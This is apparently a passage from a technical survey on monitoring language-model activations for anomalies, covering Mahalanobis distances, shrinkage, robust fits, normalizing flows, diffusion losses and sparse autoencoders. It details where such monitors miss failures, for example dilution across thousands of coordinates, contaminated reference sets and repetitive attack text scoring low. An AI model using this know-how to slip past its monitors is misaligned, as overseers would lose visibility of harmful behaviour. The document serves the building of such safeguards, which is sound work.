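Industrial statisticians have long used one alarm limit for measurements that went into the fit and a higher one for later measurements. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on monitoring factory processes, bases the first limit on the beta distribution and the second on the F distribution. With n = 10,000, these distributions imply that reference activations score about 4,096 with a standard deviation of 70, while new normal activations score about 6,940 with a standard deviation of 200. A threshold that flagged 1% of the reference activations would be near 4,260, and it would flag nearly every normal input in deployment.

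The engineer should therefore set the threshold on a separate calibration set. If data are too scarce for that, scoring each activation against a fit to all the others also removes the bias. This doesn't require n separate fits, because the left-out score is approximately D²/(1 − D²/n), where D² is the activation's score under the fit to all n. For D² = 4,096 and n = 10,000, the result is 6,938. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) instead adds each new text representation to the sample, recomputes the mean and covariance, and compares the distance with the beta distribution for fitted points. Both the beta and F limits rely on the data being Gaussian, which activations often aren't.

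The formula also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring activations resemble each other, so a million tokens from a thousand conversations contain much less information than a million unrelated tokens. Frequent readings from factory sensors are correlated in the same way, and Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025) warn in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* that ignoring such correlations can cause many false alarms. Each conversation should go entirely into either the reference set or the calibration set, because splitting one between them would make the calibration scores too low.

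### How a real shift disappears

Now suppose the engineer knows the mean and covariance exactly. As before, the squared distances of Gaussian activations average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The distances average about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all normal activations therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, and almost none lie near the mean, even though the density is highest there.

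Distances between pairs of activations concentrate in the same way, at about 90.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical activation's nearest neighbour is not much closer than its farthest. Angiulli (2019) proves in *CFOF* that standard nearest-neighbour and density-based outlier scores become almost equal for all points as the dimension grows, though more slowly for data with heavy tails. Switching from a Gaussian to nearest neighbours therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

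An anomaly that shifts an activation by five standard deviations along only one direction adds 5² = 25 to its expected score, while the score's standard deviation is 90. The AUROC is about 0.58, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches about 2% of such anomalies. A monitor that measured only that direction would catch 99% of them at the same false positive rate. The full distance would catch half of them only if the shift were about 14.5 standard deviations.

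Estimation error makes the shift even harder to detect. With 10,000 reference activations, the same shift adds about 42 to the score on average, but the standard deviation of normal scores rises to 200.

Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, prove a general version. If outliers differ from normal data only in a fixed number of directions, the expected gap in squared distance stays constant as d grows, while the random variation in the gap grows in proportion to √d. The chance that an outlier scores higher than a normal point therefore falls towards one half. They describe it as falling towards zero, but that doesn't follow from their theorem. In their simulation of 1,000 points, including 20 outliers, the outliers already became harder to separate as the dimension rose from 6 to 25 and then 50.

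More dimensions can also make outliers easier to detect. A shift of one standard deviation in all 4,096 directions would add 4,096 to the score, or 45 times the score's standard deviation. In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) simulated an outlier two standard deviations out in every dimension, and it became easier to detect as they added dimensions. They conclude that the main difficulty is irrelevant dimensions, which add noise and no signal, rather than concentration itself. A simulation in *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) supports this. Even with the true mean and covariance, the Mahalanobis distance performed worse than a more selective method because it summed over irrelevant variables.

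A slightly smaller spread among the anomalies can also outweigh a shift in their mean. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) splits a group's mean squared distance from the reference mean into the squared distance between the group's centre and the reference mean, and the spread of the group's members around that centre. In 4,096 dimensions, the spread term is about 4,096 for normal activations. If a group of anomalies has 1% less variance in every direction, its spread term is about 41 lower, which is more than the 25 added by a five-standard-deviation shift.

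### The spectrum of real activations

Real activations have very unequal variances, as in the classifier that Kamoi and Kobayashi examined. One measure of this inequality is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λᵢ are the variances along the eigenvectors. If 100 directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 100.

A low participation ratio doesn't by itself reduce the noise in the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by λᵢ gives every direction an average contribution of 1 for normal data, so a direction with a millionth of the variance of the largest one adds as much noise to the score. To benefit from the low effective dimension, the engineer has to discard the low-variance directions or give them less weight.

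The participation ratio describes only straight directions. Data can also lie on a curved surface that bends through many dimensions but is nearly flat within any small neighbourhood. Local intrinsic dimension measures the surface's dimension near a point by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a two-dimensional sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) notes that reducing the data to fewer dimensions before looking for outliers doesn't remove the difficulty of high dimensions, because that difficulty also affects the reduction step.

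Janiak and colleagues use the product of the local intrinsic dimension and the steepness of the within-class variances to choose how strongly to rescale activations. Across many ImageNet classifiers, a lower product also went with fewer missed anomalies, while neither factor was enough alone to track performance. The evidence comes from image models, so the product's usefulness for a language model's residual stream is still a guess.

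Their analysis also suggests why steep spectra cause trouble. The score equals the squared length of the deviation from the mean, multiplied by an average of 1/λᵢ weighted by the share of the squared deviation in each direction. When the λᵢ differ greatly, moving a little of the deviation from a high-variance direction to a low-variance one changes the score a lot. Scores for normal inputs can then vary widely, which may hide anomalies even if anomalies score higher on average. In one comparison, a fine-tuned BEiTv2 model separated normal and anomalous images more strongly than another version in many individual directions, but it detected anomalies no better.

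Many language models also have a few residual-stream coordinates that are hundreds of times larger than the rest, often at particular tokens such as the first. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1. The participation ratio is then about 1, although thousands of coordinates vary. Large coordinates don't affect the full Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its standard deviation, but several of the remedies below are sensitive to them. Scaling activations to unit length doesn't remove the problem, because the large coordinate mostly determines the length.

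### Simplifying the covariance matrix

The simplest remedy is a diagonal covariance matrix, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all covariances to zero. In 4,096 dimensions it has only 4,096 entries to estimate, so a few hundred activations give a usable fit. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* estimates distances this way in 4,096 dimensions from 200 clean examples.

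With the diagonal distance, the monitor can no longer detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, the points (1, −1) and (1, 1) get the same score. The diagonal distance also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the residual stream would change the scores.

Ignoring correlations also makes normal scores more variable, because correlated coordinates tend to be extreme together. If every pair of the 4,096 coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, the mean score stays at 4,096 but its standard deviation rises from 90 to 586. Ledoit and Wolf warn that imposing a structure like this without evidence for it can produce an estimate very different from the true covariance matrix.

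They propose shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ* = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI, where m = tr(S)/d.

Here tr(S), the sum of the diagonal entries of S, is the total variance, so m is the average variance. Each estimated variance λᵢ becomes (1 − ρ)λᵢ + ρm. This raises the smallest variances, lowers the largest and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The resulting matrix has an inverse for any ρ above zero, even if n is smaller than d.

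Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, give the Ledoit–Wolf weight in a convenient form. With xᵢ = hᵢ − h̄ and S computed by dividing by n,

ρ = [‖x₁x₁ᵀ − S‖² + … + ‖x_n x_nᵀ − S‖²] / (n² [tr(S²) − tr(S)²/d]),

with a maximum of 1. The norm ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how much S would change from sample to sample, and the denominator measures how far S is from mI. Noisy estimates therefore get more shrinkage. The formula doesn't assume Gaussian data. Chen and colleagues derive two alternatives for Gaussian data, one of which provably has a lower mean squared error than the Ledoit–Wolf version. The other did better in simulations when n was much smaller than d. Heavy-tailed activations would void that guarantee.

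Shrinkage is designed to reduce the average error in the covariance matrix, but the anomaly score uses the inverse of that matrix. This difference matters in low-variance directions. For Gaussian data with 4,096 coordinates and a participation ratio of 50, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an ideal shrinkage weight of about 0.21 with 200 activations and 0.005 with 10,000. A five-standard-deviation shift along a direction with a thousandth of the average variance should add 25 to the score, but it adds only 0.12 with the larger weight and about 4 with the smaller one.

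A single large coordinate can cause a similar problem by inflating the average variance, m. In the example above, where one standard deviation is 1,000 and the rest are 1, m is 245. A weight of 0.01 would raise the estimated variance of every ordinary coordinate from 1 to about 3.4. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation before shrinking avoids this, but the shrinkage target then becomes the diagonal covariance matrix in the original units, so the score again depends on the choice of axes.

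### Keeping only some directions

Another way to cut the number of estimates is to compute the distance using only the top k principal components, the eigenvectors with the most variance. Estimation is easy when n is much larger than k. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, a new normal activation has an expected score of about 101, close to the 100 for reference activations. Dilution is also much weaker because the normal standard deviation falls to about 14. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches about 26% of five-standard-deviation shifts along a kept direction, compared with 2% for the full distance. But the monitor misses any shift along the other 3,996 directions.

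Some engineers keep only the directions with the least variance. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) does so because product defects are subtle. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) argues that the main components describe how a machine varies in normal operation, so a departure along the remaining ones is more suspicious. In a language model, the high-variance directions might similarly reflect differences in topic or format that a monitor should ignore.

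This choice loses sensitivity to unusual changes in the main components and relies on the variances that are hardest to estimate. It also keeps most of the dimensions, so dilution remains severe unless k is small. The smallest variances can be largely rounding error. If so, running the model on different hardware or in a different number format might raise the scores of normal inputs.

Choosing directions means guessing where anomalies will appear, because the reference set shows how normal activations vary but not how unseen failures will differ from them. Kamoi and Kobayashi's images of house numbers stood out in low-variance directions, while Ren and colleagues' photographs, which were similar to the normal ones, stood out in higher-variance directions. Even a labelled set of known anomalies may lead the engineer to choose directions that suit only those anomalies.

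An engineer could divide the 4,096 whitened coordinates into 64 blocks of 64, score each block and flag an input if any score is too high. Each block then needs a much stricter threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. Under ideal Gaussian conditions, recall for the five-standard-deviation shift rises only from about 2% to about 6%.

Archimbaud and colleagues choose directions without labels, by looking for outliers already in the data. Their method, invariant coordinate selection, computes the ordinary covariance matrix and a second matrix that gives more weight to points with a large Mahalanobis distance. If the two matrices differ strongly along a direction, the data have unusual tails there, which a small cluster of outliers can cause. They then use a statistical test to choose which directions to keep, and on clean Gaussian data they will probably keep none.

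This method can't find useful directions in a perfectly clean reference set, but an engineer could apply it to a batch of deployment traffic that may contain incidents. It is designed for data with at most about 2% outliers and requires more observations than coordinates. If activations naturally have heavy tails, it could select directions unrelated to failures.

### When the reference set contains anomalies

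A few bad examples can greatly distort the mean and covariance. *DOD* (2025), on outlier detection in high dimensions, warns that even a single outlier can seriously distort an analysis. Bad examples are also harder to detect once they are included in the fit, because they increase the estimated variance in the direction in which they differ from the other examples.

Suppose 2% of the reference activations share a shift of 10 standard deviations along one direction. The estimated variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 3, so the same shift in a new activation raises its score by about 32 instead of 100. A larger shift helps little because it also increases the estimated variance. If a fraction ε of the reference set has the shift, the gain cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 49 for ε = 2%. In 4,096 dimensions, a gain of 49 is about half the standard deviation of scores for normal activations.

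Robust estimators reduce the influence of such points. An M-estimator gives each activation a weight that falls as its distance grows, then recomputes the mean, covariance and weights until they stop changing. Archimbaud and colleagues note that their version can break down once more than one point in d + 1 is bad, where d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, that limit is about 0.02% of the reference set, or two activations in 10,000.

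The minimum covariance determinant tolerates far more contamination. It searches for the subset of at least half the activations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the one that fits in the smallest ellipsoid. It fits the Gaussian to this subset and then reweights the full set. The subset must still contain more activations than there are dimensions. With 10,000 activations, it could be as small as 5,000, and an ordinary fit to 5,000 gives new normal activations an average score of over 22,000. The search also requires many large covariance calculations, so reducing the dimension first is more practical, provided that the bad examples haven't determined which directions are kept. In Archimbaud and colleagues' simulation, dilution affected robust distances much as it did ordinary ones.

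Another option is to remove suspicious activations and refit. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) chooses the number to remove that brings the Mahalanobis distances of the remaining points closest to the beta distribution they should follow. With heavy-tailed activations, this could discard rare but legitimate traffic to make the rest look Gaussian, and the monitor would then flag that traffic in deployment.

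Removing outliers and refitting can also reveal new outliers. *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example in which two of 20 groups of measurements exceed the alarm limit, and a third exceeds the tighter limits calculated after their removal. It recommends investigating the cause of each alarm before refitting. For a language model, someone should read the highest-scoring conversations before deleting them from the reference set, since a high score could come from either a hidden failure or an underrepresented language.

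## Learning the density with normalizing flows and diffusion models

A single Gaussian can't represent separate clusters, curved surfaces, or a coordinate whose spread depends on the values of the others. Normalizing flows and diffusion models use neural networks to learn these shapes from the activations. Both learn how to transform between the reference activations and standard Gaussian noise, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

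### Changing variables

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that maps each activation h to a vector z = f(h) of the same size. Training adjusts f until the outputs for reference activations look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of h then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(h) = p_Z(f(h)) · |det J(h)|.

Here p_Z is the standard Gaussian density and J(h) is the matrix of partial derivatives of z with respect to h. Its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a tiny volume around h.

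Suppose an activation has a single positive coordinate h whose natural logarithm follows a standard Gaussian. The flow is then z = ln h, with derivative 1/h. At h = 0.135, z is −2 and the Gaussian density there is 0.054. The flow stretches an interval of width 0.01 around h to a width of about 0.074. Both intervals hold the same probability, 0.054 × 0.074 ≈ 0.004, so the density at h is 0.004/0.01 = 0.4.

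| h | z = ln h | Gaussian density at z | Stretch, 1/h | p(h) | −log p(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | −2 | 0.054 | 7.39 | 0.399 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.92 |
| 7.39 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.135 | 0.0073 | 4.92 |

The top and bottom rows are equally far from the centre in z, but their densities differ by a factor of 55. Distance in z and −log p(h) are therefore different anomaly scores. With a Gaussian fit, they rank activations in the same order because whitening is a linear flow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere.

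### Coupling layers

The formula is only practical if f has an inverse and its determinant is cheap to compute. For an arbitrary network with 4,096 inputs and outputs, J has about 16.8 million entries, and its determinant takes tens of billions of operations per activation. Many flows avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer splits the coordinates into two halves, a and b, and changes only b:

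a′ = a

b′ = (b + t(a)) ⊙ exp(s(a)).

The functions s and t are ordinary neural networks, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Since a passes through unchanged, anyone who has the output can recompute s(a) and t(a) and recover b = b′ ⊙ exp(−s(a)) − t(a). The networks s and t do not have to be invertible, so they can be arbitrarily complicated.

The determinant is easy to compute because a′ doesn't depend on b, and each coordinate of b′ depends on only one coordinate of b. This makes J triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These are 1 for the coordinates of a and exp(sᵢ(a)) for those of b, so the log-determinant is the sum of the sᵢ(a).

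For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, and the networks return t(2) = −2.5 and s(2) = 0.5, then b′ = (3 − 2.5) × e^0.5 ≈ 0.5 × 1.65 ≈ 0.82, and the log-determinant is 0.5. Inverting the transformation recovers b = 0.82/1.65 + 2.5 ≈ 3.

One layer leaves half the coordinates untouched, so the next one swaps the halves or mixes the coordinates first. The log-determinants of stacked layers add up, and the anomaly score is

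−log p(h) = ½‖z‖² − (sum of all log-determinants) + (d/2) log(2π).

Training uses gradient descent to minimise the average of this score over the reference set. Large values of s lower the score through the determinant, but they also magnify b + t(a) and push z away from the origin, which raises the score. A large s lowers the score overall only where b + t(a) is close to zero, so t must learn to predict −b from a. A trained flow therefore tends to give high density to any input whose halves predict each other well, whether or not it resembles the reference set in other respects.

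### From pixels to features

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) used this observation to explain why flows trained on images often give a higher density to images unlike their training data than to images similar to it. In the usual design, some layers split an image's pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so the networks predict each pixel from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture. A flow trained on pictures of clothing could therefore also predict the pixels of handwritten digits.

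Splitting the image into top and bottom halves didn't solve the problem. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it to make its own prediction. Narrowing the networks s and t made both shortcuts harder. The flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower density than clothing, but a flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

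The training objective doesn't rule out such solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite list of foreign points, another density matches the first on all the training data and is as high as you like at those points. The architecture and training procedure determine which solution the flow reaches.

Flows did much better on a network's features. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the same images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted flows to the 1,792 numbers it computed for each image. These are the AUROCs:

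| Normal images | Anomalies | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |

The original images have 3,072 numbers each, less than twice as many as the features, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The features describe what an image shows, and the flow can no longer use neighbouring pixels as a shortcut.

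These results favour modelling activations, but they don't show that a flow is the best way to model them. On the hardest pair, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Kamoi and Kobayashi's single Gaussian reached 0.939. Their activations came from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which may have made the task easier.

Some coordinates of a language model's residual stream could also be correlated in the same way for nearly all text, as neighbouring pixels are in images. A flow could achieve a high density on its training data by learning these correlations, but it would then give harmful text a high density too.

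Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows to assign low density to one foreign dataset. This worked for that dataset but not for others. A flow trained to accept CIFAR-10 and reject images of faces still gave images of house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10. Training a flow to reject a few known kinds of incident may therefore do little to help it reject new kinds.

### Using the transformed activation instead

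*DAAIN* (von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to monitor a network this way, had trouble with the density itself. It fitted flows to the activations of ESPNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person and so on. It read the activations at a fixed set of random but evenly spread positions, which gave 262 or 1,784 numbers per image. An attacker who didn't know the positions would find it harder to evade the monitor.

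Von Baußnern and colleagues trained the flows on 2,975 normal images and made anomalies by adding fog or frost, changing the colours, flipping the image upside down, or applying one of four adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors). The flows did not assign these images a lower density than normal ones, so the researchers scored the transformed activation z instead of the density.

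Their best score used a histogram of each coordinate of z over normal images and added up how rare a new image's values were. With the best configuration for each score, the average AUROC was 0.723 for the histograms, 0.673 for the length of z and 0.567 for a Mahalanobis distance in z.

The determinant was probably not the main problem, because the flow in their density comparison preserved volume. Its determinant was therefore the same for every input, and its density ranked images exactly as the length of z did. Histograms can also flag values that are rare without being large, such as coordinates that are all unusually close to zero, which would count as normal if judged by length.

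With the best configuration for each anomaly, the AUROC was 1.000 for fog and flipped images and 0.850 for frost, but between 0.517 and 0.574 for three of the four attacks. The best single configuration had an average AUROC of 0.753, and catching 95% of the anomalies meant flagging 58% of normal images on average. These figures are optimistic, because von Baußnern and colleagues chose the configurations by their results on the same anomalies. They acknowledge that the false positive rate might rule out real use.

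*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026) extends the idea of testing z. Its flow maps a time series to points that should follow prescribed dynamics, and a goodness-of-fit test checks whether they do. The test can detect an anomaly even where the density is high. A language-model monitor could run a similar test over the tokens of a conversation, since a long conversation provides many values of z.

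### Learning to remove noise

Coupling layers restrict the network's architecture. Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to the data, and their networks don't have to be invertible. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) also points out this advantage.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, applied this method to language models. They used a variant called flow matching. It takes an activation h, with every coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and a random Gaussian vector ε, and mixes them:

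h_t = (1 − t)h + tε.

As t rises from 0 to 1, h_t moves in a straight line from the activation to pure noise, with constant velocity ε − h. A network u receives only h_t and t and has to predict that velocity. Training minimises

L = E‖u(h_t, t) − (ε − h)‖²,

averaged over coordinates, activations, noise vectors and values of t. Many combinations of h and ε can produce the same h_t, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. To make that prediction well, the network has to learn which activations are common. It can then generate new ones by starting from noise and following the predicted velocity backwards in small steps.

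Luo and colleagues trained networks on one billion residual-stream activations, one per token of web text, from the middle layer of a Llama model. Four networks, with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, used activations from the one-billion-parameter Llama, and a fifth, with 3.4 billion parameters, used activations from the eight-billion-parameter version. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. Each network models one token's activation at a time, so it can't detect an unusual sequence of individually normal activations.

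Nobody can inspect generated activations by eye, as one might inspect generated pictures. Luo and colleagues therefore used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

They compared the diffusion models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAEs had the easier task of reconstructing real activations, while the diffusion models started from noise.

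| Source of activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance, Llama 1B | Fréchet distance, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real activations | – | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE | 0.1 billion (1B), 1.0 billion (8B) | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | – |
| Diffusion model | 0.9 billion | 0.61 | – |
| Diffusion model | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | – |
| Diffusion model | 3.3 billion (1B), 3.4 billion (8B) | 0.53 | 5.93 |

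The diffusion models do better on both, but only slightly on the larger Llama. More importantly for monitoring, the Fréchet distance can't show any advantage they have over a Gaussian. Samples from a Gaussian fitted to the reference set match its mean and covariance by construction, so they would score close to the minimum even though they miss every cluster and curve.

A test with the language model itself is more informative. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations with noise at t = 0.5, denoised them, put them back into the eight-billion-parameter Llama and measured how much worse it predicted text. Its loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the same diffusion model raised the loss by 0.086, so it transferred reasonably well, but a monitor fitted to the base model would probably still need refitting for the instruction-tuned one.

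The diffusion loss on the smaller Llama also fell predictably with the amount of computation C, in arithmetic operations:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169).

The loss can't reach zero, because the noise used to make h_t can't be fully recovered from it. Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its estimated lower limit of 0.52. For one billion activations, the formula gives a loss of about 0.85 with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.76 with 3.3 billion.

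### Diffusion loss as an anomaly score

A diffusion model that denoises reference activations well should do worse on unfamiliar ones. Luo and colleagues suggest, by analogy with work on images, that high loss "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations", but they report no detection experiment.

The loss is related to a likelihood but isn't one. For a diffusion model, −log p(h) can't exceed a weighted sum of the denoising errors at different noise levels, plus a remainder C that hardly depends on h. With flow matching, the bound is

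−log p(h) ≤ ∫ ((1 − t)/t) · E‖u(h_t, t) − (ε − h)‖² dt + C,

where the norm sums over coordinates and the integral starts slightly above t = 0, because the weight grows without limit there. An error at t = 0.1 has a weight of 9, and an error at t = 0.9 has a weight of 0.11. The training loss weights them equally, so it can rank activations differently.

The difference has an exact form when the data are Gaussian. With an ideal denoiser, and with yᵢ and λᵢ as in the Mahalanobis distance, the two scores are, up to constants,

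- likelihood weights: ½(y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_d²/λ_d);
- equal weights: (π/4)(y₁²/√λ₁ + … + y_d²/√λ_d).

With the likelihood weights, the loss equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The plain loss divides by the standard deviation instead of the variance, which puts it between the Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances.

For the earlier pair of coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 for (3, 3) and 50 for (0.5, −0.5), which breaks the correlation. The plain diffusion loss reverses the order, with about 10 for the first point and 4 for the second. This reversal could help when the smallest variances are mostly estimation error, but it would hurt detection of anomalies like Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers, which stood out in the lowest-variance directions.

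The same network can also give the exact density. Following the predicted velocity from h all the way to noise defines a continuous flow. The log-density of h is the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path plus the integral of the velocity's divergence along the path, which replaces the sum of log-determinants. *DoFlow* (2025) uses this formula to look for anomalies in time series. In thousands of dimensions, calculating the divergence exactly takes a lot of computation.

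Other detectors score inputs without computing their density. *Flow-CAD* (2026), a method for tabular data, scores each row by its errors in predicting the velocity. It first divides each feature's error by a typical value for that feature, so that features with large natural scales don't dominate. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026), which screens computer chips, averages the error over a fixed grid of medium noise levels. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) hides coordinates instead of adding Gaussian noise. It also replaces the standard loss's time-dependent weights with an average over the hidden coordinates, so that the loss matches the score used at test time. In all these methods, the choice of weights partly determines which anomalies the monitor detects.

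### When anomalies are easier to denoise

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why an anomaly can have a lower denoising error than normal data, even with a perfect denoiser. It writes the average error on anomalies minus the average error on normal inputs as the sum of two parts. The first is the extra error on anomalies from using a denoiser built for normal data, which is never negative. The second is the difference in average error between the two groups when each has a denoiser built for it. If the anomalies are simple enough, the second part is negative and outweighs the first.

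The two clusters at −10 and 10 from the discussion of Gaussian mixtures show why the noise level matters. With a lot of noise, the input's cluster can't be identified, so the denoiser outputs a value near the midpoint. That value is far from every normal input but close to an anomaly at 0. With the data rescaled to variance 1, the ideal denoiser's squared error at t = 0.8 is about 0.09 for the midpoint and 1.5 for a normal input. At t = 0.2 the cluster can be identified, and the errors are about 15 for the midpoint and 0.2 for a normal input. Averaging over all noise levels gives the midpoint the higher error here, but a monitor that used only high noise would accept it.

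Tests on images show that this problem occurs in practice. Javid and colleagues compared detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. A method based on a diffusion model's reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 0.817, but it scored 0.462, below chance, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. The diffusion model's likelihood averaged only 0.584, so a score closer to a true density does not necessarily detect anomalies better.

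Their own method raised the average to 0.897. It combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly one of the denoiser's intermediate layers reacts to small changes in the noisy image. In the two-cluster example, uncertainty about the cluster makes the ideal denoiser very sensitive near the midpoint, even at noise levels where its error there is small. Javid and colleagues choose the layer and the weights using normal images only, so an activation monitor could use the same procedure. Their main tests used images, so the benefit for language models is unknown.

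Repetitive text could cause the same problem in a language model. If an attack repeats a string whose activations are very predictable, its diffusion loss might be lower than that of ordinary prose.

### A partial test on protein models

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) comes closer to testing Luo and colleagues' suggestion. Hinjos and Urcelay trained the same kind of diffusion model on activations from ESM-2, a model of amino-acid sequences, then pushed held-out activations in a direction associated with hydrophobicity. The average diffusion loss rose steadily with the size of the push, from 0.869 to 1.743. They kept each activation's length fixed, so the rise was due only to the change in direction. Adding noise to the pushed activations and denoising them once brought the average loss back down to 0.944.

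The diffusion loss therefore does rise when activations are artificially displaced, but the strongest displacement was large, rotating the activation by roughly 33 degrees. Hinjos and Urcelay report no AUROC or false positive rate for this use, and a rise in the average is weak evidence of how much individual scores overlap. A Mahalanobis distance might have risen just as clearly. The failures that matter for safety arise from the model's own processing of an input and may move activations much less.

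Their results also show that these models need a lot of data. For the smaller ESM-2, with 320 dimensions, increasing the training set from 100 million to 500 million activations reduced the largest diffusion model's Fréchet distance from 4.1 to 2.4 times the minimum achievable with real samples. By comparison, a few thousand independent activations would be enough for a rough Gaussian fit in 320 dimensions.

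This makes it harder to choose what counts as normal. One billion tokens is a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, far more than people could check by hand. Luo and colleagues used general web text, which contains plenty of harmful material, so some of that material would score as normal under their model. An engineer could train a model on web text, fine-tune a copy on a smaller set of approved conversations, and use the difference between the two models' losses as the score. This would resemble the relative Mahalanobis distance and would partly correct for some activations being easier to denoise than others.

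### What would show a gain over a Gaussian

A richer model should help most when normal activations form several clusters or lie on a curved surface, and anomalies fall in the gaps. It could also learn that a value is normal in one context and unusual in another. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the distribution of a language model's answer activations from its context. A monitor could use this to check whether an answer's activations are unusual for that question.

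Better modelling doesn't remove the dilution problem, however, because a flow's ½‖z‖² and a diffusion loss both still add up thousands of coordinates.

The first thing to check is whether the activations contain any structure that a Gaussian misses. For a flow, this means comparing the average log-density of held-out normal activations under both models. For flow matching, a simple formula gives the Gaussian's result. The best linear denoiser, which is also the best possible one for Gaussian data, has a loss of

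(π/2) × (average standard deviation along the eigenvectors),

measured after the same rescaling of coordinates. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, this would be 1.57. If a tenth of the directions held nine-tenths of the variance, it would be 0.94. Luo and colleagues' formula gives about 0.76 for their largest model of the smaller Llama, which a Gaussian would match if the average standard deviation were 0.48. A low diffusion loss is therefore evidence of richer structure only if it is clearly below the Gaussian value for the same activations.

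A better fit to normal data doesn't guarantee better detection. To demonstrate better detection, researchers would have to compare the flow or diffusion model with a well-tuned Mahalanobis distance using the same layer, reference set and calibration set, and measure recall at a low false positive rate on failures that influenced neither design. They should repeat the training with different random seeds, since two flows can fit the reference set equally well and disagree elsewhere. The most convincing result would be a group of harmful conversations that the flow or diffusion model consistently detects and the Mahalanobis distance consistently misses.

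## Scoring with sparse dictionary features

Gaussians, flows and diffusion models all score an activation using thousands of coordinates that mean little individually. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the monitor can instead compute its score from a short list of features, many of which people can interpret. A reviewer can then see which features raised the score.

### Encoding and reconstruction

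An SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, then uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz.

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either off or active with some positive strength. Each column of the matrix D is a direction of length 1, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. The columns together are the dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates. Training minimises

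L = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which discourages the use of many features. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, with strengths 3 and 4, reconstruct the activation (3, 4) with a penalty of 7λ. The third alone, with strength 5, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it.

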